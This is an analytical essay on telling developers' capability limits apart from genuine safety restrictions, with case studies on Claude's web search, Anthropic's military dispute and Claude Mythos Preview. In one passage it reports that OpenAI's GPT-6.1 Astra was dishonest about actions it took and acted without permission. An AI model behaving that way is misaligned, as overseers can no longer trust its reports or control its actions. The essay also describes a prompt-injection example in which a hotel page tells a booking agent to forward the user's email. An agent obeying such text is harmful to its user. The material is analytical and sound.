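# When AI developers describe capability limits as safety choices

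## How a capability limit and a safety choice can look the same from outside

AI developers often hold a product back, or release it with some features switched off, and give safety as the reason. The restriction may be a safety choice, meaning that the developer could offer the product or feature but withholds or limits it to prevent harm. It may also reflect a capability limit, meaning that the developer or its system cannot yet do something well enough, such as run the model for millions of customers, act without blunders, or detect misuse. The two often occur together, and companies tend to announce them in the same words.

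In June 2025, Apple explained why it had not yet released the smarter version of its voice assistant Siri that it had promised a year earlier. "This work needed more time to reach our high-quality bar," said Craig Federighi, the company's top software executive (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

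Siri fell short of Apple's standard because it did not work reliably. Willison (2025) relayed journalist Mark Gurman's report that the new features functioned properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, and Federighi's plainest explanation, quoted in ChannelNews' *Apple Admits Siri Delays, Unveils AirPods Upgrades Amid iOS 26 Backlash*, was that Siri was not reliable enough to be an Apple product. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without human help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

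Jain's summary was that the model was not reliable enough to release safely, so its unreliability was itself the safety problem. Yet the Scripps News headline, *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026), attributed the delay to too much capability. Someone who read only the headline would expect a less capable model to solve the problem, whereas the interview suggests that the model needs to behave better.

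In June 2024 OpenAI postponed a new voice mode for ChatGPT by a month. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, the company said it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content, improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. It said wider release would depend on meeting "our high safety and reliability bar". TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* took that phrase as a hint of further delay. The Decoder reported that the launch was postponed "for safety reasons" and listed the other work afterwards. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the statement which of these reasons would have been enough by itself to delay the release.

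### From a trained model to a product

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The testing that follows can surprise developers, because they discover what a model can do after training rather than specifying it beforehand (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Some of the tests look for dangerous abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company picks tasks that represent a kind of misuse, such as a cyberattack, and sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which stronger precautions apply. It then maps the threshold to a score on those tasks.

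If the model scores high enough, it needs safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, filters or required approvals that stop a released system from causing harm. Many filters are classifiers, separate models that label requests or outputs (as cyberattack-related, for example) so that the system can block or reroute them. OpenAI says its GPT-Live voice models have checks that run during the conversation and can steer the reply, interrupt it or end the call. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf in browsers and files, also need protection against prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in a file contains instructions the user did not intend. For example, a hotel's page might contain a hidden instruction for a booking agent to forward the user's email.

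The developer reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, covers training data, the company's internal use of the models, their abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and then the safeguards. Because the developer writes the card, it is evidence from a party with a stake in what it says.

Then the developer has to serve the model, which means running it on owned or rented computers each time a customer sends a request. Access usually widens in stages, from staff to selected partners or a small group of subscribers, and finally to general availability, when any paying customer can use the product. When Apple's rebuilt Siri did arrive in September 2026, owners of suitable iPhones had to join a waiting list, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026).

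Staged access has a serious safety rationale. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that a developer who keeps the model on its own servers can vet users, monitor what they do and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful, none of which is possible once people have downloaded a copy. The same arrangement is a convenient way to sell software. Shevlane writes that OpenAI restricted the interface to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of worry that people would use an open copy to mass-produce disinformation. A waiting list may likewise be a safety precaution, or the developer may not have enough computers to serve everyone at once.

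A release can stall on any of the following:

- Serving capacity: the developer lacks the computing power to run the model for everyone who wants it, a possibility that matters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
- Speed and cost: answers arrive too late, or cost more than customers will pay.
- Reliability: the product fails too often, as Siri did, or fails in ways that cost its user money, a worry with agents such as OpenAI's web-browsing Operator.
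- Missing safeguards: no classifier catches the misuse, or the classifier produces so many false positives (harmless requests that it wrongly flags) that the product becomes useless.
- Law: a regulator has not approved the product, or the rules differ between countries. Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27*, noted that matters were still unsettled for users in the EU and China, and a gap that follows borders suggests rules more than engineering.
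- Competition: release would teach rivals something.
- Government request: officials ask the developer to wait, perhaps without letting it say so.

Competition also keeps evidence from the public. The evaluation organisation METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public little means of checking METR's conclusions.

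### Four cases

Whether a limit undermines or supports a safety claim depends on how the limit and the danger are connected. A shortage of chips harms nobody, but an agent that ignores its user's restrictions or a chatbot without a working filter can harm many people. There are four possible connections, and the examples given for them are invented.

1. Relabelled limit: the capability limit alone explains the restriction, and safety is a label. *A company has chips enough to run its video generator for a thousand customers, and announces that for safety's sake it will admit only a thousand "trusted creators".*
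2. Conditional restriction: the limit is what makes the product unsafe, so the safety reason is sincere but lasts only as long as the limit. *A travel agent program books the wrong flight one time in twenty, and its maker does not let it spend money.*
3. Pure safety choice: the product works, the developer could sell it tomorrow, and it withholds the product only to prevent harm. *A program copies any voice from ten seconds of audio, cheaply and well, and its maker keeps it off the market for fear of fraud.*
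4. Double reason: either the limit or the danger would have sufficed. *A chemistry model gives real help with making poisons, and each answer costs $900.*

Jain describes GPT-6.1 Astra as a conditional restriction. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works well because bad brakes are both an engineering failure and a reason not to sell the car, and it would be odd to accuse the carmaker of using safety to hide the engineering failure. Similarly, an outsider's discovery of a capability limit behind a safety announcement does not by itself show that the developer was deceptive. Baronchelli added, though, that the published information did not show how likely this model was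 to cause harm.

Telling these cases apart helps predict when a restriction will end. Once the video company has its new chips, it will release its generator, however much harm the generator can do. The travel program will be allowed to spend money once its error rate is low enough, and a sincere developer can say beforehand how low that is. Such a statement is an exit condition, the stated circumstance in which the developer will lift the restriction. More chips make no difference to the voice copier, which will stay restricted until its maker has a safeguard, defences against fraud improve, or the maker gives in to commercial pressure. Cheaper computing would remove one of the two reasons for restricting the chemistry model, and only then would outsiders learn whether the safety reason had any influence.

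OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on November 17, 2026, fifty days after announcing that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. One would expect a successor that soon if the restriction was conditional, but also if the company preferred to skip a disappointing version. The date therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations unless the behaviour that failed the tests had improved.

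Users who build a business on a model need this forecast most directly. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called companies' procedures for deciding who gets what access "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". They proposed that a developer's report on such a decision state what would have to be true for the decision to change. They also observed that a company may prefer whichever form of access brings in the most paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users.

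A voluntary restriction that exists because chips are scarce protects the public only until the chips arrive, and a regulator who had mistaken the shortage for caution would then have no rule in place. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed OpenAI's decision in the Science Media Centre's collection but wanted independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions. A competitor with more computers can ignore a capability limit that was described as a safety choice and release its own product, but if the restriction is purely a safety choice, the competitor ought to ask whether that product carries the same danger.

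### Inability arguments and safetywashing

Developers also justify releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to do the harmful thing. This inability argument is one way to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. For the argument to succeed, *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) requires that the system be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer removed every restriction and let anyone download it.

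In their argument, a red team (testers who play the attacker) first lists ways in which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm. It then designs easier proxy tasks, chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the real plans. Finally, the developer shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training aimed at them. This argument assumes that the extra training brings out what the model can do, that the model will not gain the ability while it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. If any of these assumptions is false, the failed tests are much weaker evidence that the model is unable to cause the harm.

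Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rely on inability, and expected that argument to stop working once models crossed dangerous thresholds. By 2026 the argument had become harder to make. In June, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities with its 38 hard software tasks. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,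 found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Rapid improvement makes a finding of inability go out of date sooner, and poor measurement makes it less certain to begin with.

The same weakness can be a reason both for and against releasing a model, because harm can come about in different ways. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, from mistakes, where the system does not recognize that its output will cause harm. A model with too little skill to plan a cyberattack may delete the wrong files for the same reason. Greater ability makes misuse more harmful but mistakes less common. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, along with staged deployment, automatic checks on actions, and keeping the system out of situations with extreme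 stakes.

This overlap makes room for safetywashing, a term that *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. A developer that presents something it cannot do as something it has chosen not to do is doing nearly the reverse. Both practices depend on an audience that cannot tell capability from safety.

Ren and colleagues tried to separate the two by measurement. They took dozens of language models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models differed most. A model's position along that direction is its capabilities score. For the chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in test results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking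 by capabilities score.

On MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation with general ability was 78.7%. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues reason that a safety test with a similarly high figure does not measure something very distinct from general ability. A developer could raise the score by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on safety. The finding concerns benchmarks, and a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

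Safety and capability are only partly correlated in AI agents, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures. How often an agent uses its tools correctly is largely independent of how often it obeys a prompt injection, and training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability more than general gains in capability would predict. A developer that says it is waiting for a more capable model may therefore not get a safer one. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was better than its predecessor at finishing a job alone but worse at staying within what its user had authorised.

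## Write down what was restricted, the reason given and what would end it

An outsider judging a restriction should first write down exactly what the developer restricted, the reason in the developer's own words, any condition for ending the restriction, the date, and who said it. Most people get a developer's explanation second-hand from a journalist or reviewer who has shortened it, and the shortened version often includes a reason the developer never gave.

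The record should describe the restriction narrowly. Developers often release a product with one part switched off, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it launched its ChatGPT agent with memory disabled, and the record should then name that part. It should also say if a feature is missing only for some people, such as free users or users in one country, or only from the developer's own app while other companies offer it using the same model. The date should be included too, and it matters most when a developer revisits its decision several times, as OpenAI did while it released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019. The record should also identify the speaker, because a chief executive's signed statement commits a company to more than a product manager's remark in an interview does, and a reporter's paraphrase doesn't commit it to anything.

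### Claude's missing web search

Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude on March 14, 2023. Claude could not search the web for the next two years, and many people came to believe that Anthropic had left search out for safety reasons.

The earliest explanation comes from launch day, when Roth reported in *Google-backed Anthropic launches Claude, an AI chatbot that’s easier to talk to* that Claude could not access the internet because, according to Anthropic, it was designed to be "self-contained", the only word Roth put in quotation marks. The word describes how the product worked, which was that Claude answered from what it had learned in training and fetched nothing. Roth reported no reason for the design, safety or otherwise.

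*Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic's launch post of the same day, does not use the word or give a safety reason for leaving search out. Anthropic listed search among the tasks Claude could help with and said it was working with partners to connect Claude to "sources of solid, real-time information", such as those in the search engine DuckDuckGo. One result of that partnership was DuckAssist, a DuckDuckGo feature that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology to answer queries from Wikipedia and related sources.

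This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic objected in principle to connecting a language model to a search engine. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Anthropic worried specifically about open web access. A search company that gives a model a few passages from Wikipedia takes a smaller risk than a chatbot maker that lets its model read any page on the web, so a cautious developer could accept the first and refuse the second. But Anthropic did not draw that distinction in the post.

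Anthropic described Claude's lack of internet access most plainly in *Claude in Slack*, an undated page about a version of Claude that worked inside the office chat program Slack. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Claude* dates that version's launch to March 30, 2023. Anthropic warned customers that Claude had no internet access and "cannot (yet!) look things up". The warning appears in a list of shortcomings, which also says that Claude made mistakes in complicated arithmetic, invented details, did not know the day's date and could not "(yet!)" take actions in the real world. Anthropic probably wasn't withholding search on principle, since it listed the limit alongside bad arithmetic and wrote "yet".

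Even "no internet access" was a little too broad. ZDNET noted that Claude in Slack could follow links that users shared, so the exact restriction was that Claude could not look for pages by itself.

Reviewers supplied the safety reason. Android Authority's *What is Claude AI and how does it differ from ChatGPT?*, which cites investment figures from late 2023, said that internet access "goes against Anthropic's ethical principles to limit its exposure to potentially dangerous content", but gave no source. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier statement to its Slack customers that Claude had already "read a lot on the internet".

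O'Leary (2024), in *Claude and the Pursuit of AI Safety*, was more careful, listing the lack of live search as a fact about the product without saying that Anthropic had a safety reason for it. But the review is about Claude as the "safe" chatbot, and it ends by suggesting that "a safe and accomplished information handler" with no need of live search would stand out from ChatGPT and Gemini. A quick reader could easily take the missing feature for part of the safety design.

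When Claude gained web search in March 2025, Digital Watch's *Web access comes to Anthropic Claude chatbot* reported that Anthropic had "resisted" the feature, "insisting" that Claude was meant to be self-contained, and that market pressure appeared to have changed the company's stance. Roth had written only that Anthropic "says" Claude was meant to be self-contained. The stronger verb made a product description read as a position that Anthropic had defended against critics and then given up for commercial reasons.

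Inaccurate wording of this kind can make a developer look better or worse than it should. Android Authority credited Anthropic with a principle, and readers who believed that would conclude from Digital Watch's account that Anthropic had abandoned it. The 2023 wording contains no such principle. Anthropic told customers that Claude could not yet look things up, and Claude was able to do so two years later.

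The Verge's *Anthropic’s chatbot Claude can finally search the web now* reports that Scott White, Anthropic's product lead for Claude, was asked why search had taken so long. He answered, "We're doing a lot of these things in parallel," and added that the problem was complex because such features are deeply integrated with the model. The article reports nothing from White about holding search back to prevent harm.

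The same article contains something like a safety reason, but it comes from the reporter, who doesn't quote White as agreeing with it. The reporter explains that language models give answers of varying accuracy, that adding web search makes this worse, and that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue on pizza after drawing on joke comments from Reddit. White's own point about accuracy was that Claude cites its sources, so users can check them. Someone summarising the article from memory might well attribute the pizza example to Anthropic, which is a good reason to copy out the words and note whose they are.

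White's answer is not very informative, because it would fit a shortage of engineers as well as a hard technical problem. A product lead promoting a new feature also has little reason to dwell on old worries about it. Anthropic may have had such worries in private, for instance that a chatbot that reads web pages is open to prompt injection, but the record should contain only the reasons it gave publicly. If an old internal memo came to light, it would go in as a new entry with its own date.

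How late Anthropic was to add web search depends on what counts as search. The Verge dates ChatGPT's search prototype to July 2024, and Neowin's *Anthropic announces that Claude can finally now search the web* dates its extension to all users to that December. But Android Authority had already listed internet access as a feature for paying ChatGPT subscribers, and Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing were connected to the internet when Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. Willison's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could all search by March 2025. Anthropic was therefore eight months behind ChatGPT's prototype and at least twenty months behind Bard and Bing.

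The Verge's reporter found the gap strange because the search company Perplexity was already using the same models to search the web. The restriction therefore applied to Anthropic's own chatbot, not to the models behind it. If Anthropic had thought a Claude model with web access was dangerous, it would probably have objected to Perplexity's product too.

*Claude can now search the web* (Anthropic, March 20, 2025) announced the feature for paying users in the United States, and a May 27 update covers its worldwide availability. On this evidence, the lack of search was a capability limit in the broad sense that Anthropic had not yet built search into its chatbot. The evidence also suggests that the people who presented the lack of search as a safety choice were outside the company.

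### Two refusals in one statement

A developer's own wording can also be hard to record correctly, especially when one document gives different reasons for different restrictions. In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, over what the military could do with Claude. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War* accurately reported that, in a months-long dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was refusing to remove safeguards against two uses, fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. But a reader who relied only on that article would probably record one refusal with one moral reason.

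In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) justifies the restriction on surveillance by saying that some uses of AI "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and the restriction on weapons by saying that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

Both restrictions are narrower than the headlines suggest. Amodei writes that the Department already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The surveillance restriction concerns mass surveillance inside the United States, and the company supports lawful foreign intelligence work. The weapons restriction covers only systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose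 and attack targets on their own. Anthropic does not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. According to Amodei, Anthropic's contracts with the Department had never included either restricted use.

On surveillance, Amodei argues that AI has changed what a government can do with information it can already legally obtain. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and combining millions of them by hand would be impractical. A powerful AI system can automatically combine them into a full picture of each person's life, across a whole population. He calls this "incompatible with democratic values".

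Amodei's argument about weapons is different. Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objects that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, so supplying them for this purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. Amodei adds that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be trusted to exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, and that they need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

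A simple way to tell the two kinds of reason apart is to ask what would remain of the objection if the technology worked perfectly. A perfectly reliable model with good guardrails would remove all of Amodei's stated objections to autonomous weapons, but it would make the surveillance problem worse by assembling more accurate profiles of more people. The weapons refusal is therefore a conditional restriction that would end once AI systems are reliable enough and proper guardrails exist. The surveillance refusal is a pure safety choice, and Amodei mentions no improvement in the technology that would end it.

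Amodei writes that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The word "yet" does not set an exit condition here, though someone scanning for temporary language might record it as one. If the law did catch up in the way Amodei has in mind, it would prohibit the surveillance, and Anthropic's restriction would stay in place as a legal requirement.

It is unclear what would meet the weapons condition, because Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those with no human in the loop and then says they need proper oversight. If oversight means that a person approves each attack, the weapon is no longer fully autonomous, and nobody could meet the condition. If it means testing beforehand, limits on where the weapon may operate and review afterwards, engineers and officers could in principle meet it. Amodei does not say which he means. The second reading fits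 better with his remark that these weapons may prove critical, and with Anthropic's offer to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable. A company that objected to the weapons in themselves would be unlikely to offer to help build them. Amodei says the Department did not accept the offer.

According to Amodei, the Department would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use" and removed the safeguards in both cases. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems if the company kept them, and to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei says the government had never before given to an American company. It also threatened to force the safeguards' removal under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reported the same demands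 but took them from Amodei's statement, so it is not independent confirmation.

Under the Department's standard, the armed forces may use a product in any way the law allows, whatever the supplier thinks. A serious argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and Amodei accepts that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". His answer, at least on surveillance, is that the law is out of date. Legality is irrelevant to the weapons restriction, because a lawful weapon can still be unreliable. The demand for "any lawful use" would have lifted both restrictions, whatever the reason for each.

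Amodei also calls two of the threats contradictory, because one implies that Anthropic is a security risk and the other that Claude is essential to national security. But they may be compatible, since a department that thinks a product is essential might for that reason see a supplier who can refuse to provide it as a risk.

On March 4 the Department of War confirmed the designation in a letter. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the action was not legally sound and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. He added that the designation plainly covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department, not everything the Department's contractors did with Claude.

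### How to read an exit condition

The least informative way to say what would end a restriction is a word or phrase such as "yet", "today" or "for now". A customer who read Anthropic's "(yet!)" in 2023 could gather that the company expected Claude to look things up one day, but not what had to happen first or how long it would take. A record should quote the wording and add that the developer stated no condition.

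A condition that names a standard but not the level required is somewhat better. OpenAI's "high safety and reliability bar" for ChatGPT's voice mode showed which qualities had to improve, but only OpenAI could tell when they had improved enough. Amodei's condition for autonomous weapons has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify an error rate, a test or who would judge the result. A checkable condition is easier to write for the invented travel program from the previous section. It could be fewer than one wrong flight in a thousand, which anyone with the booking records could check.

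If the standard for ending a restriction is vague, a developer can declare it met when a rival releases something similar, or unmet when a customer is troublesome. There can also be an honest reason for the vagueness. If nobody has worked out how to measure the reliability of an autonomous weapon in battle, a precise figure would only look rigorous. The developer can still say what kind of evidence it would accept and who should examine it.

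It is also important to check whether a condition has more than one part. Amodei asks for both reliability and guardrails, so a much more reliable model alone would not meet the condition. A journalist who wrote in 2028 that models had become reliable and that Anthropic therefore had no excuse left would be leaving out the guardrails.

Even if the condition is met, the developer may not be obliged to lift the restriction. Amodei explains why Anthropic will not supply fully autonomous weapons now, but he does not promise that it will supply them later. If the systems became reliable and the guardrails existed, Anthropic's stated reason for refusing would no longer apply, but it could still refuse for another reason. It would then have to state that reason, and an outsider with a dated record of the original one could see that it was new.

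Finally, the record should list the exit condition separately from other events that might end the restriction. An order under the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its weapons restriction while the models were as unreliable as before, so the reason for the restriction would still have applied.

### The record for both cases

The form below has one column for each restriction. Amodei's statement takes up two columns because the entries for surveillance and weapons differ in both the reason given and what would end the restriction.

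| | Claude's web search | Mass domestic surveillance | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Anthropic's own chatbot could not search the web; in Slack it could open links that users shared | Anthropic will not supply Claude for mass surveillance inside the US; lawful foreign intelligence is allowed | Anthropic will not supply Claude for weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop; partial autonomy is allowed |
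| Reason given | No safety reason: Claude was "self-contained" and "cannot (yet!) look things up" | Values: "incompatible with democratic values" | Present unreliability: "simply not reliable enough", and guardrails "don't exist today" |
| Exit condition | None stated, though "yet" suggests that search would come | None | AI systems become reliable enough and proper guardrails exist; no measure and no judge named |
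| Date | March 14, 2023 for "self-contained"; the Slack page has no date | February 26, 2026 | February 26, 2026 |
| Source | Roth, quoting one word from Anthropic; Anthropic, on its Slack page | Amodei, in a statement on Anthropic's website | Amodei, in the same statement |

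## Check whether the developer could have served the product: Claude Mythos Preview

Once a developer has publicly given its reason, an outsider can ask whether it had any alternative. For a model that already works, that depends largely on whether the developer had the capacity to serve it. A company without enough computers must turn customers away even if the model is harmless.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a difficult case because the model was dangerous and the company was also short of capacity. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was too good at breaking into software to release to the public. That month the company also admitted that its infrastructure was stretched. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released a model of the same class to the public, with new safeguards and at a much lower price.

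### What outsiders can see of a developer's capacity

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they set aside for customers, so outsiders have to infer it from prices, usage limits, outages, waiting lists and data centre deals, all of which can have other causes.

Developers charge for a model by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. They set one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model writes. A model that needs more computing per token generally costs more, so a high price suggests the developer can serve fewer people with the chips it has. But a developer with no close rival can also charge more because customers will pay it.

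Usage limits are better evidence of a shortage of computing capacity if they change with the time of day. Hiner (2026) reported that Anthropic was adjusting how quickly Claude users reached their limits on weekdays between 8 am and 2 pm Eastern time. A restriction meant to prevent harm would apply at all hours, so a limit that tightens at busy hours almost certainly reflects a shortage.

Hiner also reported that outages had taken Claude below 99% uptime, which means more than about seven hours of failure in a month. Outages are weaker evidence, since faulty software can cause them as easily as heavy demand. Anthropic's *Opus 4.6 elevated rate of errors* (2026) records an 83-minute failure in mid-April that affected Claude's apps and its interface for developers. Anthropic did not give a cause. The failure began at 11 pm in California, well outside the hours when Anthropic was rationing use.

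A fall in quality is harder still to interpret. In March and April, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found that its work had got worse, and some suspected the company of lowering quality to save computing power. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic eventually blamed three changes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its messages between tool uses to 25 words. Anthropic said it had reduced the reasoning to make the tool respond faster. Less reasoning also uses less computing power, so the company's explanation and the users' suspicion could both be partly right.

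Anthropic was more direct about capacity in general. It told Nolan that demand had grown at an unprecedented rate and that "our infrastructure has been stretched to meet it", particularly at peak hours. It also said an expanded partnership with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity in the coming months. Such deals indicate how much capacity a company expects to need, but the company can't use that capacity to serve customers until the computers are running.

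A waiting list is ambiguous too, because the developer may be short of people to vet the applicants and not of chips.

### The announcement of April 7

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations received access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could do a lot of work without paying it.

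In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's maker does not know about and so has not fixed) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human help. This skill can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the decision against general availability was "largely due to" these capabilities. The word "largely" leaves room for other reasons, which the company did not name there.

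The model had not crossed a line in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy on which precautions apply at which level of dangerous capability. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In its summary of the assessment under that policy, Anthropic discusses chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. It covers cyberattacks in a separate part of the card, which probably explains how the model could alarm the company without triggering the policy.

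Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos Preview at its own discretion. This may show unusual caution, since the company did more than its rules required. But a voluntary restriction is also easier to combine with a commercial motive, and outsiders had no preset threshold to check the decision against.

The announcement gave a condition for wider release. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available but eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these on a forthcoming model in its less powerful Opus series, where a failure would do less damage. The condition does not specify how good the safeguards had to be, and it does not mention computing power. Willison thought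 the security risks were credible and the delay was reasonable.

### The argument about Anthropic's computers

The next day OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reviewed the memo in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, which gives computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to reach three or four gigawatts by the end of 2026 and seven or eight a year later, while OpenAI was planning for 30 by 2030.

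This claim appeared in about half a dozen places that month, but the coverage drew on two OpenAI memos and so was not independent confirmation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported the first, a memo to investors, on April 9. The Edge Singapore carried Bloomberg's story, including OpenAI's remark that "compute is now a product constraint". Quartz (2026) summarised the same memo and credited Bloomberg and CNBC. Nolan, writing in Fortune, cited the second, an internal memo first reported by CNBC, in which OpenAI's revenue chief accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep" in failing to secure enough computing power. Both memos describe Anthropic as operating on a "meaningfully smaller curve".

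All these reports rely on a claim by OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic for customers and, as Quartz noted, for investors, with both companies moving towards going public. The journalists established that OpenAI made the claim, but not that its estimate of Anthropic's capacity was right.

Even if the estimate was right, a company's total gigawatts are a poor guide to how well it can serve a particular model. A developer divides its computers between training new models and running existing ones, and customers differ widely in how much they use. Anthropic earned much of its money from programmers and companies, whose agents can work for hours on a single request, so counting app users badly understates its load. On OpenAI's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. An outside estimate gave Claude's app 20 million monthly users, while Nolan reports 900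 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Those figures don't show that Anthropic had plenty of capacity.

*Release tension* (April 16, 2026) noted that Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, and inferred that it needed far more computing power to run. Restricted access would let Anthropic add customers only as capacity allowed. The inference is sensible, but the credits weaken it because they mean that partners mostly don't pay the listed price. That price may be there to discourage wasteful use of a scarce model, and it doesn't show what the model costs to run or what the public would pay.

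The Financial Times reported in April that, according to its sources, Anthropic was delaying wider release until it could serve the model reliably. This was closer to direct evidence than OpenAI's comparison of data centres because it concerned the reason for the restriction. However, an outsider cannot tell how much the sources knew or what they stood to gain. Stories that only repeated the Financial Times report added no independent evidence.

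Amodei rejected the suggestion in May, saying that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's computing power. The public figures make this plausible. Nolan puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion. Even if partners had used all $100 million in credits within two months, at list prices, Mythos would have accounted for about 2% of sales over that period. If prices roughly follow computing costs, its share of computing power was similarly small.

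But about fifty organisations were using the model. Restricting a model may itself keep its use of capacity very low, so Amodei's answer does not show how much capacity Anthropic would have needed if every Claude customer had been able to choose it.

### From a missing safeguard to a public release

On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. It also returned to the exit condition, saying that general access to "Mythos-level capabilities" would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop".

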